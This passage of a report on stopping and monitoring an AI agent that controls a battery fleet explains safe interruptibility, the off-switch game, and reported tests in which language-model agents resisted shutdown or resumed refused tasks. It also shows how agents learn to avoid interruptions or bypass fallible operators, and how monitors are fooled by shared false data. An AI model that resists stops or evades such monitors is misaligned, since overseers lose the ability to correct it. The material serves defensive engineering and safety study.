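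A default schedule avoids a frozen setpoint by giving the device a plan for an ordinary day. Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require new chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm. However, whoever writes the schedule can't know the conditions on the day it will be used. If the battery fleet's default is to recharge at 02:00, when power is usually plentiful, losing the agent on a night when several power stations are out of service would add as much as 100 MW of demand when supply is short.

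A fallback controller responds to current conditions, which makes it the best choice for most equipment that cannot just stop. It fails if the agent has already taken the equipment beyond the range from which the fallback can recover, a danger the Simplex design guards against. It also fails if it uses the same broken sensor as the agent. If a reactor's temperature sensor is stuck at 80 °C, the fallback will not add cooling when the reactor reaches 100 °C.

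Even a good fallback can cause a jolt as it takes over. If the agent has a valve 42% open and the fallback starts from an old value of 60%, the valve moves by 18 percentage points although nothing in the plant has changed. Engineers prevent this by having the fallback continuously track the valve's actual position and start from there.

### When the stop is the disturbance

If all 20,000 batteries are discharging at full power and the company orders them to zero, the grid loses 100 MW within seconds, as though a small power station had failed. A large interconnected grid would absorb this easily, but an island's grid might not, and power flows could reverse on the lines of a single district.

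Switching to a gentler fallback can still cause a sudden loss of supply if every battery does it at once. If the average home uses 0.8 kW at 18:00 and each battery starts supplying only its own household, the fleet's discharge drops from 100 MW to 16 MW, and the grid loses 84 MW.

Data centres in the United States have caused a simultaneous change on a larger scale. Power Magazine reports that a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line on the evening of 10 July 2024. The fault disturbed the local voltage, and data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* puts the lost demand at about 1,500 MW, which the grid's operators had not anticipated. Planners had always prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not of large customers. A sudden drop in demand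 raises the frequency, because generation then exceeds demand, and raises the voltage, because less power flows through the lines.

No agent or stop command was involved. Each site protected itself, and sites with similar rules reacted to the same event. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls one such rule "3 strikes you're out", under which the equipment tolerates a couple of voltage disturbances and disconnects from the grid after the third. This looks like success from inside a data centre, and Power Magazine points out that the data centre's own event log does not show the grid trouble as a problem.

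PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, lists a later loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and its largest so far on 22 July 2026. PJM brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard is 30 minutes. The American Public Power Association reports that it did so by quickly ordering power stations to produce less. The protection on the line had worked as designed. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, complained that the data centres "are disconnecting too early".

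Two months before that event, on 4 May, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about large computing sites. *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions for grid companies. They should find out how fast each site's demand can change, at what voltage it disconnects, and when it reconnects. They should also study what would happen if many sites disconnected at once, test new sites at full load and no load, install fault recorders, and set up a way to give the sites instructions. An earlier alert had shown that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such sites.

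Companies had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions. The alert goes to grid companies, not to the data centres, which NERC is only now working to register. The proposed threshold for registration is 20 MW at a single high-voltage connection. A fleet of 5 kW batteries would never meet it, even though together they can change their output by far more than 20 MW.

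### Spreading the stop over ten minutes

The same random wait of up to ten minutes that would keep battery fleets from all reacting to a price at once can also spread out a stop. About 2,000 batteries then stop each minute, so the grid loses 10 MW a minute instead of 100 MW at once, and other power stations have time to respond. Because there are so many batteries, the number stopping in a particular minute will usually be within 100 of 2,000, a loss of 9.5 to 10.5 MW. The local controllers can apply the wait without any communication.

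Britain already requires something similar for car chargers. Under the Smart Charge Points Regulations, a charger must normally apply a random delay of up to 600 seconds, with a new delay chosen each time to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. Without the delay, every car whose cheap tariff begins at the same moment could start charging together.

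*Smart charge point regulations explained*, by the charger manufacturer myenergi, notes that the ten-minute delay does not apply to a charger that is changing its consumption at an energy company's request (demand response). This exception makes sense because a grid in trouble may need a quick response. But chargers coordinated by a single company are also the most likely to act together, so the company has to stagger their responses itself. The maximum delay can also be adjusted remotely, and anyone who could set it to zero on many chargers would remove the protection.

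Spreading the stop over ten minutes makes it slower. As the fleet goes from 100 MW to zero, it delivers about 8.3 MWh that the operator no longer wants. Coverage 30 seconds after the command is about 5%, compared with 98% without spreading. In the earlier example, the operator's response ended 6 minutes 41 seconds after the fault began. With spreading, the last batteries stop nearly 17 minutes after the fault began.

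That is acceptable if the company is stopping the agent as a precaution, but not if the batteries are overloading a power line that will disconnect in one minute. The company can avoid the worst of the trade-off by giving the stop command two speeds. The 500 batteries in the affected district stop immediately, so the grid loses at most 2.5 MW at once, and the other 19,500 take ten minutes. An overheating battery should never wait. The local controller therefore needs the reason for a stop as well as the command.

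### Handing control back to people

Companies often name a human operator as the final fallback, but that person may be poorly prepared to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including the job of taking over when the automation fails. But people lose skills they do not use, and someone who has only watched a process has little feel for how it responds. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of what the process was doing, whereas an operator who has to take over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time to do this.

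Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would not have that experience. At Yokkaichi, operators worked two valves manually until an agent took over in 2022, so the plant still has people who know how, but whether it will in 2040 depends on training.

Later evidence supports a more specific version of the argument. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their ability to scan instruments and handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample was small, and airlines require regular simulator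 training that few plant or battery operators receive.

In a more recent example from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or workloads may explain part of the drop, and it did not examine doctors taking over from a system that had failed.

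Nobody can choose 20,000 setpoints every five minutes, so operators cannot control the battery fleet manually in the ordinary sense. Instead, they take over by selecting one of a few prepared modes, such as serving households, holding the present output or reducing it to zero over ten minutes. This requires little dexterity but a good deal of judgement about the state of the grid, the kind of skill that Casner's pilots had lost. The company could preserve that skill by having operators run one district without the agent for an afternoon each month, which would also test whether the modes still work.

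### Who decides that the agent may resume

Restarting after a stop also has to be safe. HSE advises that a protective trip should not reset itself without good justification. If an overheated battery reconnected as soon as it cooled, it would heat up and trip again, and this might repeat all night. Requiring a person to reset it means that someone looks at the battery before it reconnects.

The same rule would be unworkable for leases. With a 15-minute lease, the fleet has about 11,600 needless stops a day, and approving the restarts at three minutes each would take a person 580 hours. A battery that stopped only because its broadband failed can safely restart when lease renewals resume, but one that tripped on a safety limit or was stopped by an operator should stay stopped until a person decides otherwise.

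Aviation has the clearest procedure for a whole fleet. After two incidents with lithium-ion batteries in January 2013, the US regulator grounded the Boeing 787. Airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez notes that the regulator's order set no return date and did not wait for the accident investigation to finish. Requiring evidence that the risk was gone is more useful than setting a deadline or requiring a complete explanation.

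AI's one partial precedent came in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The company trained an automatic filter, called a classifier, to block the demonstrated way around its safeguards. Access then returned in stages, with the last stage on 1 July. No AI law prescribed those steps. Perez proposes that any emergency order to stop an AI system specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them.

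The battery company can write such a rule for itself, perhaps modelled on Norway's older railway signals. Lundteigen describes how two separate controllers must agree before a signal turns green, while either one alone can take the green light away. Similarly, either the duty operator or the safety engineer could stop the agent, but both would have to approve its return. At least one of them should have no responsibility for the fleet's trading income, which falls for every hour the agent is off.

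They would also need to restart the fleet gradually. After a long stop, thousands of batteries may be empty, and recharging them all at once would add up to 100 MW of demand. The company could return one district of 500 batteries to the agent for a day, compare the district's meter readings with the agent's commands, and then add more districts. Each step should be based on those readings and on logs that the agent cannot alter, because an agent that wrote its own record could influence the decision to switch it back on.

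## Whether the agent will accept being stopped

A battery does nothing to avoid a stop command, but an agent that learns from its results might. If the agent receives reward for reaching a target and none while it is off, it can get more reward by avoiding stops, even without anything like a survival instinct.

### Learning from interruptions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying earns a larger reward because the owners consider it more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside and sort. If so, the owners have changed which job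 it prefers, when they only wanted to protect it from the rain.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Such an agent does not avoid or seek interruptions. A single term in an agent's learning rule can determine whether it is safely interruptible.

Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, store a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The value is the total future reward the agent expects, with later rewards counting for less. After every step the agent moves the old value part of the way towards a new estimate, the target:

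*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* · target

The learning rate *α* sets how far the value moves. The methods differ only in the target:

Q-learning: target = *r* + *γ* · (highest *Q* of any action in the next situation)

Sarsa: target = *r* + *γ* · (*Q* of the action actually taken in the next situation)

Here *r* is the reward just received and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards.

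This version of the battery illustration adapts an example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof. In a normal round, the agent can sell power cautiously for a reward of 0.9 or at full power for a reward of 1. Selling at full power leads to a busy round, in which the agent can sell again for 1 or idle for 0. The round after a busy one is normal either way. With *γ* = 0.5, always selling at full power is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always selling cautiously is worth 1.8. In the busy round, selling is therefore worth 2 and idling is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

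Now the operator starts interrupting half of the busy rounds by forcing the agent to idle. The table shows the first target the agent calculates for selling at full power.

| What happens in the busy round | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sells again | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| The operator forces it to idle | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

Q-learning ignores the interruption because its target uses the best available action, regardless of which action was taken. Sarsa's target includes the forced idling. As Sarsa's values settle, the value of selling at full power falls to 1.7, below the 1.8 for selling cautiously, so the agent stays out of the busy rounds where the operator could stop it. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa fixes this by calculating the target from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption, which makes Sarsa safely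 interruptible too.

### What the proof requires

The proof covers a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, with bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation forever, while increasingly favouring the best one. An operator who always interrupted the same situation would prevent this, so Orseau and Armstrong let the agent ignore some stop commands. The probability that a command takes effect has to rise towards 1, for example as

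*θ* = 1 − *c* / log *t*

where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 and 288 rounds a day, the battery agent would still ignore about 9% of stop commands after a year. With *c* = 0.01 it would ignore less than 0.1%, but it would also explore interrupted situations much more slowly. Neither is attractive for an emergency stop. The company can avoid the problem by training the agent in a simulator and fixing its behaviour before it controls any batteries, at the price of an agent that no longer adapts.

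Real plants also violate the other conditions. A plant cannot return to normal operation after its reactor explodes, and nobody would let an agent try every valve position forever. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of environments, but no computer could run that agent. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of storing values, can be made safe as easily. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

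The proof also assumes that the reward describes the task correctly. Suppose an operator stops the agent because a battery is overheating, and the reward doesn't account for heat. A safely interruptible agent will overheat the battery again, because it is designed not to learn from being stopped. The company has to account for heat in the reward or the operating limits.

An agent that acts as if it will never be stopped doesn't prepare for being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent interrupted every night at 2 am should plan its work around the interruption, and that getting it to do so may require a completely different solution.

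### When several agents learn together

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that a learning rule that is safe for one agent can fail when several learn side by side. In its example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car is rewarded for speed and penalised for driving too close to the car in front. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, accepting a small penalty, because Adam then never brakes. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it even when there is snow on the road.

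The same could happen in the battery illustration if each of the 40 districts had its own learning agent. The operator might avoid stopping a district while its neighbour is drawing power from it. If stopping the district would reduce the neighbour's reward, the neighbour's agent could learn to keep drawing power to prevent the stop.

El Mhamdi and colleagues require that, given the situation and the actions taken, what an agent learns from a step must not depend on how often people interrupt. Q-learning agents meet this requirement if each records the actions of all the others, because it can then see what a stopped neighbour did. But even with two possible actions per battery, 20,000 batteries have 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of actions, a number with 6,021 digits. Agents in large systems therefore often record only their own actions.

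Those agents fail the requirement. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. B normally chooses 0 nine times in ten, so A earns 0.9 on average by choosing 0. If an operator forces B to choose 1 in half of the rounds, A's average falls to 0.45. A cannot detect that an interruption caused the drop, so it learns that 0 is a poor choice.

The fix is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the steps with an interruption. If an operator interrupts each of 40 district agents in one step in 1,000, they discard about 4% of their experience. With 20,000 battery agents and the same rate, almost every step would include an interruption, leaving the agents practically nothing to learn from. The signal also has to reach every agent, which is difficult when 400 batteries are offline.

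The company must also be careful about which rounds it discards. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof relies on interruptions that depend on the situation before a step, not on the step's outcome. If the company instead deleted every round that ended in an overload, the agents would learn that overloads never happen.

### The off-switch game

A suitable learning rule prevents an agent from learning to avoid stops it has experienced. But an agent that plans ahead can work out what it would lose by being stopped, even if it has never been stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an agent has reason to leave its off switch working. The agent in the paper tries to benefit a human but is unsure how much a proposed action is worth to them. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

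Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Agent's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the human | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |

By asking, the agent gains 0.6 over switching itself off and 0.8 over acting directly. In general, its incentive to ask is

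Δ = E[*p*(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where *U* is the action's worth, *p*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows it, and E denotes an average over the agent's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action might be either good or bad.

Human mistakes weaken the agent's incentive to ask. If the operator chooses wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 0.6 − 1.4*e*, so the agent should still ask unless the operator is wrong more than about 43% of the time. But for an agent that is 95% sure the action is good, acting directly is worth 0.85 and asking is worth 0.95 − 1.05*e*, so it should ask only if the operator is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. At the one-in-ten failure rate that HSE typically assumes for operators, this agent would do slightly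 better by bypassing the operator.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states that an agent has less incentive to allow a stop if it is too certain about what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. Resisting a stop is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The danger comes from an agent that is confident and wrong, because that is the agent people most need to stop.

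The result also depends on the agent sharing the human's goal. A battery agent rewarded only for trading income is certain about what it should maximise. When an operator stops it to protect a power line, the agent learns nothing that helps it earn more, so in this model it has no reason to preserve the off switch.

### When only the agent knows

In the original game, the human has all of the agent's information. A battery operator more often lacks some of it, because the agent can process thousands of readings that no person has time to examine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) allows each side to know things that the other doesn't.

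Suppose the numbers are the same, but only the agent can tell whether the action is good. The operator knows only the odds, expects the action to be worth −0.2 on average and stops it every time, so asking is worth 0. An agent that acts when the action is good and switches itself off when it is bad averages 0.6. An agent with exactly the operator's goals therefore does better by not asking.

This assumes that the operator infers nothing from being asked. If the operator knew that the agent asks only about good actions, the operator could approve every request, and asking would also yield 0.6. But approving every request would be no check on the agent, because the operator would approve even if the agent had misread its sensors.

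Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision alone without loss. The problem is harder when each side has private information. In their example, an agent helps a person delete files. The agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern, and the person knows which operating system version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

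| Operating system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The highest average, 1.75, comes from having the agent run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, but cannot stop the legacy code, even on the computers where it does harm.

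Giving the operator more information can make the agent ask less often before it acts. In a variant with three versions, Garber and colleagues let the operator see the full version number instead of only its first digit. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the agent now runs one type of code without asking, although it previously asked about both.

If the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. The effect of partial communication is less predictable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the agent one more possible message changes its best policy from always asking the human to almost never asking.

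In the battery example, the operator's attention is more of a limit than the network. Reporting whether each of 20,000 batteries is healthy takes only 2.5 kilobytes, but nobody can absorb 20,000 reports during a three-minute decision. The operator needs a summary of the facts that could change the decision, such as the expected load on each power line and how certain the agent is about it. Separate meters can confirm some of this. Better communication cannot correct a faulty sensor that both the operator and the agent trust, and an agent whose goals differ from the operator's could send a misleading summary.

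The company can also require the agent to ask even when asking lowers the expected payoff. Garber and colleagues note that the payoff in such a model may not include everything people care about. In the first example, the requirement lowers the expected payoff by 0.6 per decision, which may be acceptable for one daily schedule but not for 5.76 million setpoints. The loss could be larger in practice, because the model includes no penalty for the act of asking and covers only a single decision.

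### Evidence from language-model agents

These theoretical models describe what an ideal agent has reason to do, and real agents may behave differently. According to Perez, language models from several companies have resisted shutdown in controlled tests. Perez also cautions that the test situations were stylised, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

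In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents in more realistic situations with no malicious instructions. In one, a hospital assistant under pressure to summarise patient records quickly could send them to an outside service. Perez reports that the rate of misbehaviour connected with resisting shutdown was 15.8%, among the lowest for any motive, compared with 26.0% for minimising effort. Even 15.8% would be far too high for an agent that controls 100 MW, but it doesn't predict how often a deployed agent would resist. Language models generated the scenarios and judged the answers, although people checked the judgements. Chen and colleagues found that safety instructions and guardrails had unstable or limited effects.

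Perez considers gradual drift a more common failure in realistic settings. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step looks acceptable, but together they leak data. The paper's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It uses earlier runs to estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes if that probability is too high.

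In 72 test runs of simulated office and software tasks, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught about half of the violations. However, Dhodapkar and Pishori labeled the violations with mostly the same rules that the monitor uses to track risk, so the results partly show how well the monitor predicts its own classification. Those rules cannot detect whether an email actually contained confidential data. If a similar monitor worked as well for the battery agent, which acts in five-minute rounds, the operator would get about 18 minutes of warning, but nobody has tested one on physical equipment.

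An agent may also act on a request after refusing it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that correctly called a request unsafe but later began to carry it out. The software around them did not treat the refusal as final, so they continued planning. Likewise, an agent's written statement that it has stopped is no evidence that its commands have ended.

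Agents can also accept a stop too easily. In the case Perez cites, the agent that shut itself down for a stranger had judged the person's identity mainly by display name and tone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which documents the case, suggests that agents check the owner's permanent user ID in every conversation. Orseau and Armstrong likewise intend their agent to respond only to the kinds of interruption its designers specify, such as a digitally signed message. The battery company should have separate software check the signature, because an agent that decides which stop orders are genuine could reject a real one.

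### External controls and training

Perez concludes that stopping the agent must depend on controls it cannot alter, disable or circumvent. A language model only produces output, and a separate program turns that output into actions, using credentials for the equipment. Withdrawing those credentials stops the actions whatever the model writes. An external gate and a lease are also outside the agent's control. The company can test such a control by applying it to one district and reading the meter, whereas a test of the agent's willingness to stop covers only the situations the testers thought to try.

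Attempts to build guaranteed obedience into the agent have run into difficulties that support Perez's conclusion. Perez describes a proof by Thornley that agents meeting conditions that seem modest will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Benavoli and colleagues show that no finite penalty can rule out disobeying a stop command in every case, since a reward of 1,001, for example, outweighs a penalty of 1,000. They propose giving stop commands absolute priority over every other goal, but this still requires surrounding equipment that can reach a safe state.

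There is still a good case for also training agents to accept stops. External controls take time and may have gaps, such as a credential the company has forgotten. An agent that accepts the stop won't use that credential to send new schedules. It can also tell the operator what it was about to do and which batteries have unusual schedules, which makes a safe handover easier. People also need evidence to decide whether to stop an agent, and Perez warns that the agent can corrupt that evidence. Independent meters show the agent's physical effects but not its plans.

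When a gate blocks a command, it interrupts the agent, and an agent that learns the way Sarsa does may change its behaviour to avoid the gate. The learning rule therefore still matters for any agent that keeps learning during operation, even if the gate works perfectly.

The company should probably design its external controls assuming the agent will not cooperate, and use training to reduce how often it has to depend on them. Suppose the external stop fails once in 100 attempts and a trained agent resists once in 20. Both would happen together once in 2,000 attempts if the two failures were independent, but the company cannot rely on that figure because an agent that resists may also look for gaps in the external controls.

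## How to test monitoring and stopping

The one-in-100 failure rate for the external stop was an assumption. The battery company can replace it with a measurement, but first it has to decide what counts as a successful stop. A command that reaches every battery within 30 seconds still fails if the sudden change overloads a power line.

### What to measure

| Measurement | Definition | Battery illustration |
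|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the start of a fault until a monitor registers it | 3 minutes for a wrong setpoint |
| Time to stop | From the order until a device no longer follows the agent, as a median and for the slowest 1% | Seconds for most batteries, minutes for some offline ones |
| Coverage | Share of devices on which the stop command takes effect within a stated time | 98% after 30 seconds |
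| Physical effect after the stop | Largest change the stop causes in power, voltage, temperature or level | A loss of up to 100 MW, at once or over ten minutes |
| False stops | Stops when nothing was wrong with the agent or the equipment | 11,600 lapsed leases a day with a 15-minute lease |
| Time to restore safe manual operation | From the order until the equipment is in a mode an operator chose, and independent readings confirm it | District meters show that the batteries are serving households |

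The median stopping time doesn't show how long the slowest devices take. The slowest 1% of the fleet is 200 batteries, with a combined power of up to 1 MW. Suppose the company orders a fast stop, without the random wait, and keeps repeating the command for batteries that reconnect. With 15-minute leases, about 157 offline batteries (0.8% of the fleet) are still following the agent after 30 seconds, so more than 99% have stopped. With one-hour leases, about 346 are still following it after 30 seconds, and it takes about 14 minutes for 99% of the fleet to stop.

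Lapsed leases should count towards the time to stop but not towards coverage. Otherwise, the company would record almost 100% coverage after 15 minutes even if the stop command had not arrived anywhere.

### From a simulator to an unannounced drill

CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to start with quick, simplified tests on systems built for testing, then move to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, and only then test in live operation. An unannounced drill is a useful last step.

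In a simulation, the company can stop the fleet thousands of times in a night, including in conditions too dangerous to create with real devices. This is the best way to find logic errors, such as a procedure that deletes schedules while the agent can still send new ones. But the simulation leaves out any kind of battery failure that its programmers didn't think of.

The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which testers connect real local controllers to a computer that simulates the battery, the inverter and the grid. Each controller receives the signals it would receive in a garage, so testers can see how its actual software handles a late message, a restart or a slow clock. These tests run in real time. If each run takes 20 minutes, including the wait for a 15-minute lease to lapse, 3,000 runs take 1,000 hours on one test rig. CISA points out that virtual controllers are faster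 when the test doesn't need to model physical effects.

Laboratory equipment can also be too simple. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a language model controlling small physical systems and lists the experiment's limits: the processes were slow, the model tracked a single setpoint, and the fault scenarios did not come from real plant data, alarms or automatic shutdowns.

Testing on a small live group, such as one district of 500 batteries, adds real broadband lines, installation mistakes and householders who have unplugged their routers. Australia's experience with rooftop solar suggests that these conditions matter a great deal. Testing in one district limits the possible disturbance to 2.5 MW, but a group this small cannot show what happens when 20,000 batteries change mode or reconnect to the same server at once.

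An unannounced drill tests people as well. An operator who knows about a drill is already watching the right screen, so an announced drill is a poor measure of how quickly anyone would notice a fault at 3 am. Drills take up staff time and disturb customers, so the company can hold only a few, and the results will be statistically weak.

### Faults to inject

A stop mechanism will usually pass a test in which everything else works. Testers therefore create faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection.

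| Fault | How the testers create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost messages | Discard 2%, then 10%, then 50% of messages, including stop commands | Batteries that miss the command stop when their leases lapse |
| Old or frozen reading | Repeat the last value, first with its old time stamp and then with a new one | The agent's authority shrinks in the first case, and a separate meter exposes the second |
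| Device that confirms but does not obey | Program a test controller to report a stop while it keeps discharging | The district meter shows less change than the confirmations imply |
| Cloud outage | Cut the connection between the cloud service and the supervisory system | Batteries change to their fallback at staggered times |
| Absent operator | Leave an alarm unanswered | The alarm goes to a second person, and then the district's leases end automatically |
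| Stop during a parallel task | Order a stop while the agent is sending setpoints to one group and schedules to another | No command with the old permission number takes effect |

Testers should repeat the last fault many times, at slightly different moments, because the failures Khan found in agent frameworks depended on which actions were running at the same time.

Testers should also combine faults, since real ones can coincide, as they did in Ohio in 2003. Six faults make 15 pairs, which is few enough to test every pair.

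Another fault to test is a plausible but wrong answer from a language model, which Du and Chan model as a disturbance that is usually small but occasionally large. A lost message leaves the old setpoint in place, whereas a wrong answer replaces it with one that the equipment accepts as valid. A tester could send setpoints that are wrong by 0.5, 2 and 5 kW to find out how large an error has to be before a monitor detects it.

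### When the agent and its monitor share false readings

In the most thorough recent example of fault injection, *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested what happens when an agent and the gate that checks its commands both rely on the same false data. The test used a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations totalling 8.13 MW. An agent or any other program could request that some of them be allowed to export more power, which raises the voltage. A request was safe if every voltage stayed within 5% of nominal.

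Xia kept two models of the network. One represented the true grid and was hidden from both the agent and the gate. The other held the operator's records and estimates. Xia could corrupt the second model and still score every decision against the first, which avoids the circularity of Rafy's main TwinGridShield test.

In an example with invented numbers, the true voltage at one house is 1.046 times nominal, and the request would raise it by 0.008 to 1.054, above the limit of 1.05. False readings have lowered the operator's estimate to 1.038. The agent and the gate both add 0.008 to that estimate and get 1.046, so both classify the request as safe. The gate would reject the request if it used an independent household meter that reads 1.046.

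Xia built a gate that makes this second check. It reads a few household meters that don't share the suspect data channel, adds the predicted voltage rise to each reading and compares the result with the limit. It chooses the meters where the request should raise the voltage most. If it chose them by estimated voltage, false data could make it skip the house in danger.

About half of the 1,654 requests were unsafe, and all were deliberately close to the limit. When false data was designed to look consistent, a conventional gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it also checked for bad readings. The independent gate approved 3.1%, but it also rejected 22% of the safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit. Feeding the same meter readings into the operator's general estimate worked less well. When Xia set both methods to reject the same number of safe requests, the method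 using the general estimate approved 32% of the unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 8%.

Xia then designed attacks specific to each gate and found a gap in the independent gate. After Xia closed the gap, 20% of unsafe requests still got through. The company should expect a similar rise, from 3.1% to 20%, when its testers switch from a fixed list to looking for weaknesses in its own design.

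False data can come from ordinary record errors as well as from attackers. Xia also tested these errors, such as a solar installation listed on the wrong phase (one of the three wires that carry the supply) or an inverter setting that is off but recorded as on in the register. The usual consistency checks found large errors but missed small ones like these. To catch them, the gate can make part of the requested change and check whether the voltage responds as predicted.

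### How many trials are enough

Suppose a stop works in all of *n* independent trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any *p* up to the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

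Thirty trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 10%, 300 show that it is below about 1%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.1%. If one of *n* trials fails, the limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials.

The 20,000 batteries in the fleet run the same software, so a single error can affect all of them at once. If an error makes every controller ignore stop commands in the hour when the clocks go back, a test on any other day will miss it, however many batteries take part. Stopping the whole fleet once therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is below 0.015%, as 20,000 independent trials without a failure would.

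Statisticians can express this as a correlation, *ρ*, between the outcomes of any two batteries. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. As a rough guide, *n* correlated trials are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *n* = 20,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the fleet is worth about 100 trials, so a perfect result shows a failure rate below about 3%. Adding batteries hardly helps, because at that correlation even a million of them are worth no more than 100 trials.

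Engineers who design safety systems call this problem common-cause failure. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a system of three identical components that works as long as two of them do. One failure in ten disables all three, and these failures account for about 87% of the time the system would be unable to respond. Adding a third component doesn't solve the problem. In the formulas that *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces from the international standard, the term for hidden common-cause failures is the same whether one of two devices must work or two of three.

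One fleet-wide stop gives good evidence about failures that are separate, such as unplugged routers, but it is only one trial of everything the batteries share, including the stop server, the software version and the operator. To show that fewer than one fleet-wide stop in 100 fails for a shared reason, the company would need 300 successful stops, which would take 25 years at one a month. It will therefore have to rely mostly on simulation, tests of the separate parts, and differences between devices. For example, it could install each software update on half the fleet a month before the other half.

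### How often to test a dormant mechanism

A stop mechanism is idle most of the time, so a fault in it stays hidden until somebody uses or tests it. Suppose such faults arise at a rate of *λ* a year and the company tests the mechanism every *τ* years. At time *t* after a successful test, the probability that the mechanism has failed is about *λt*. Averaged over the whole interval, this gives

average unavailability ≈ *λτ*/2

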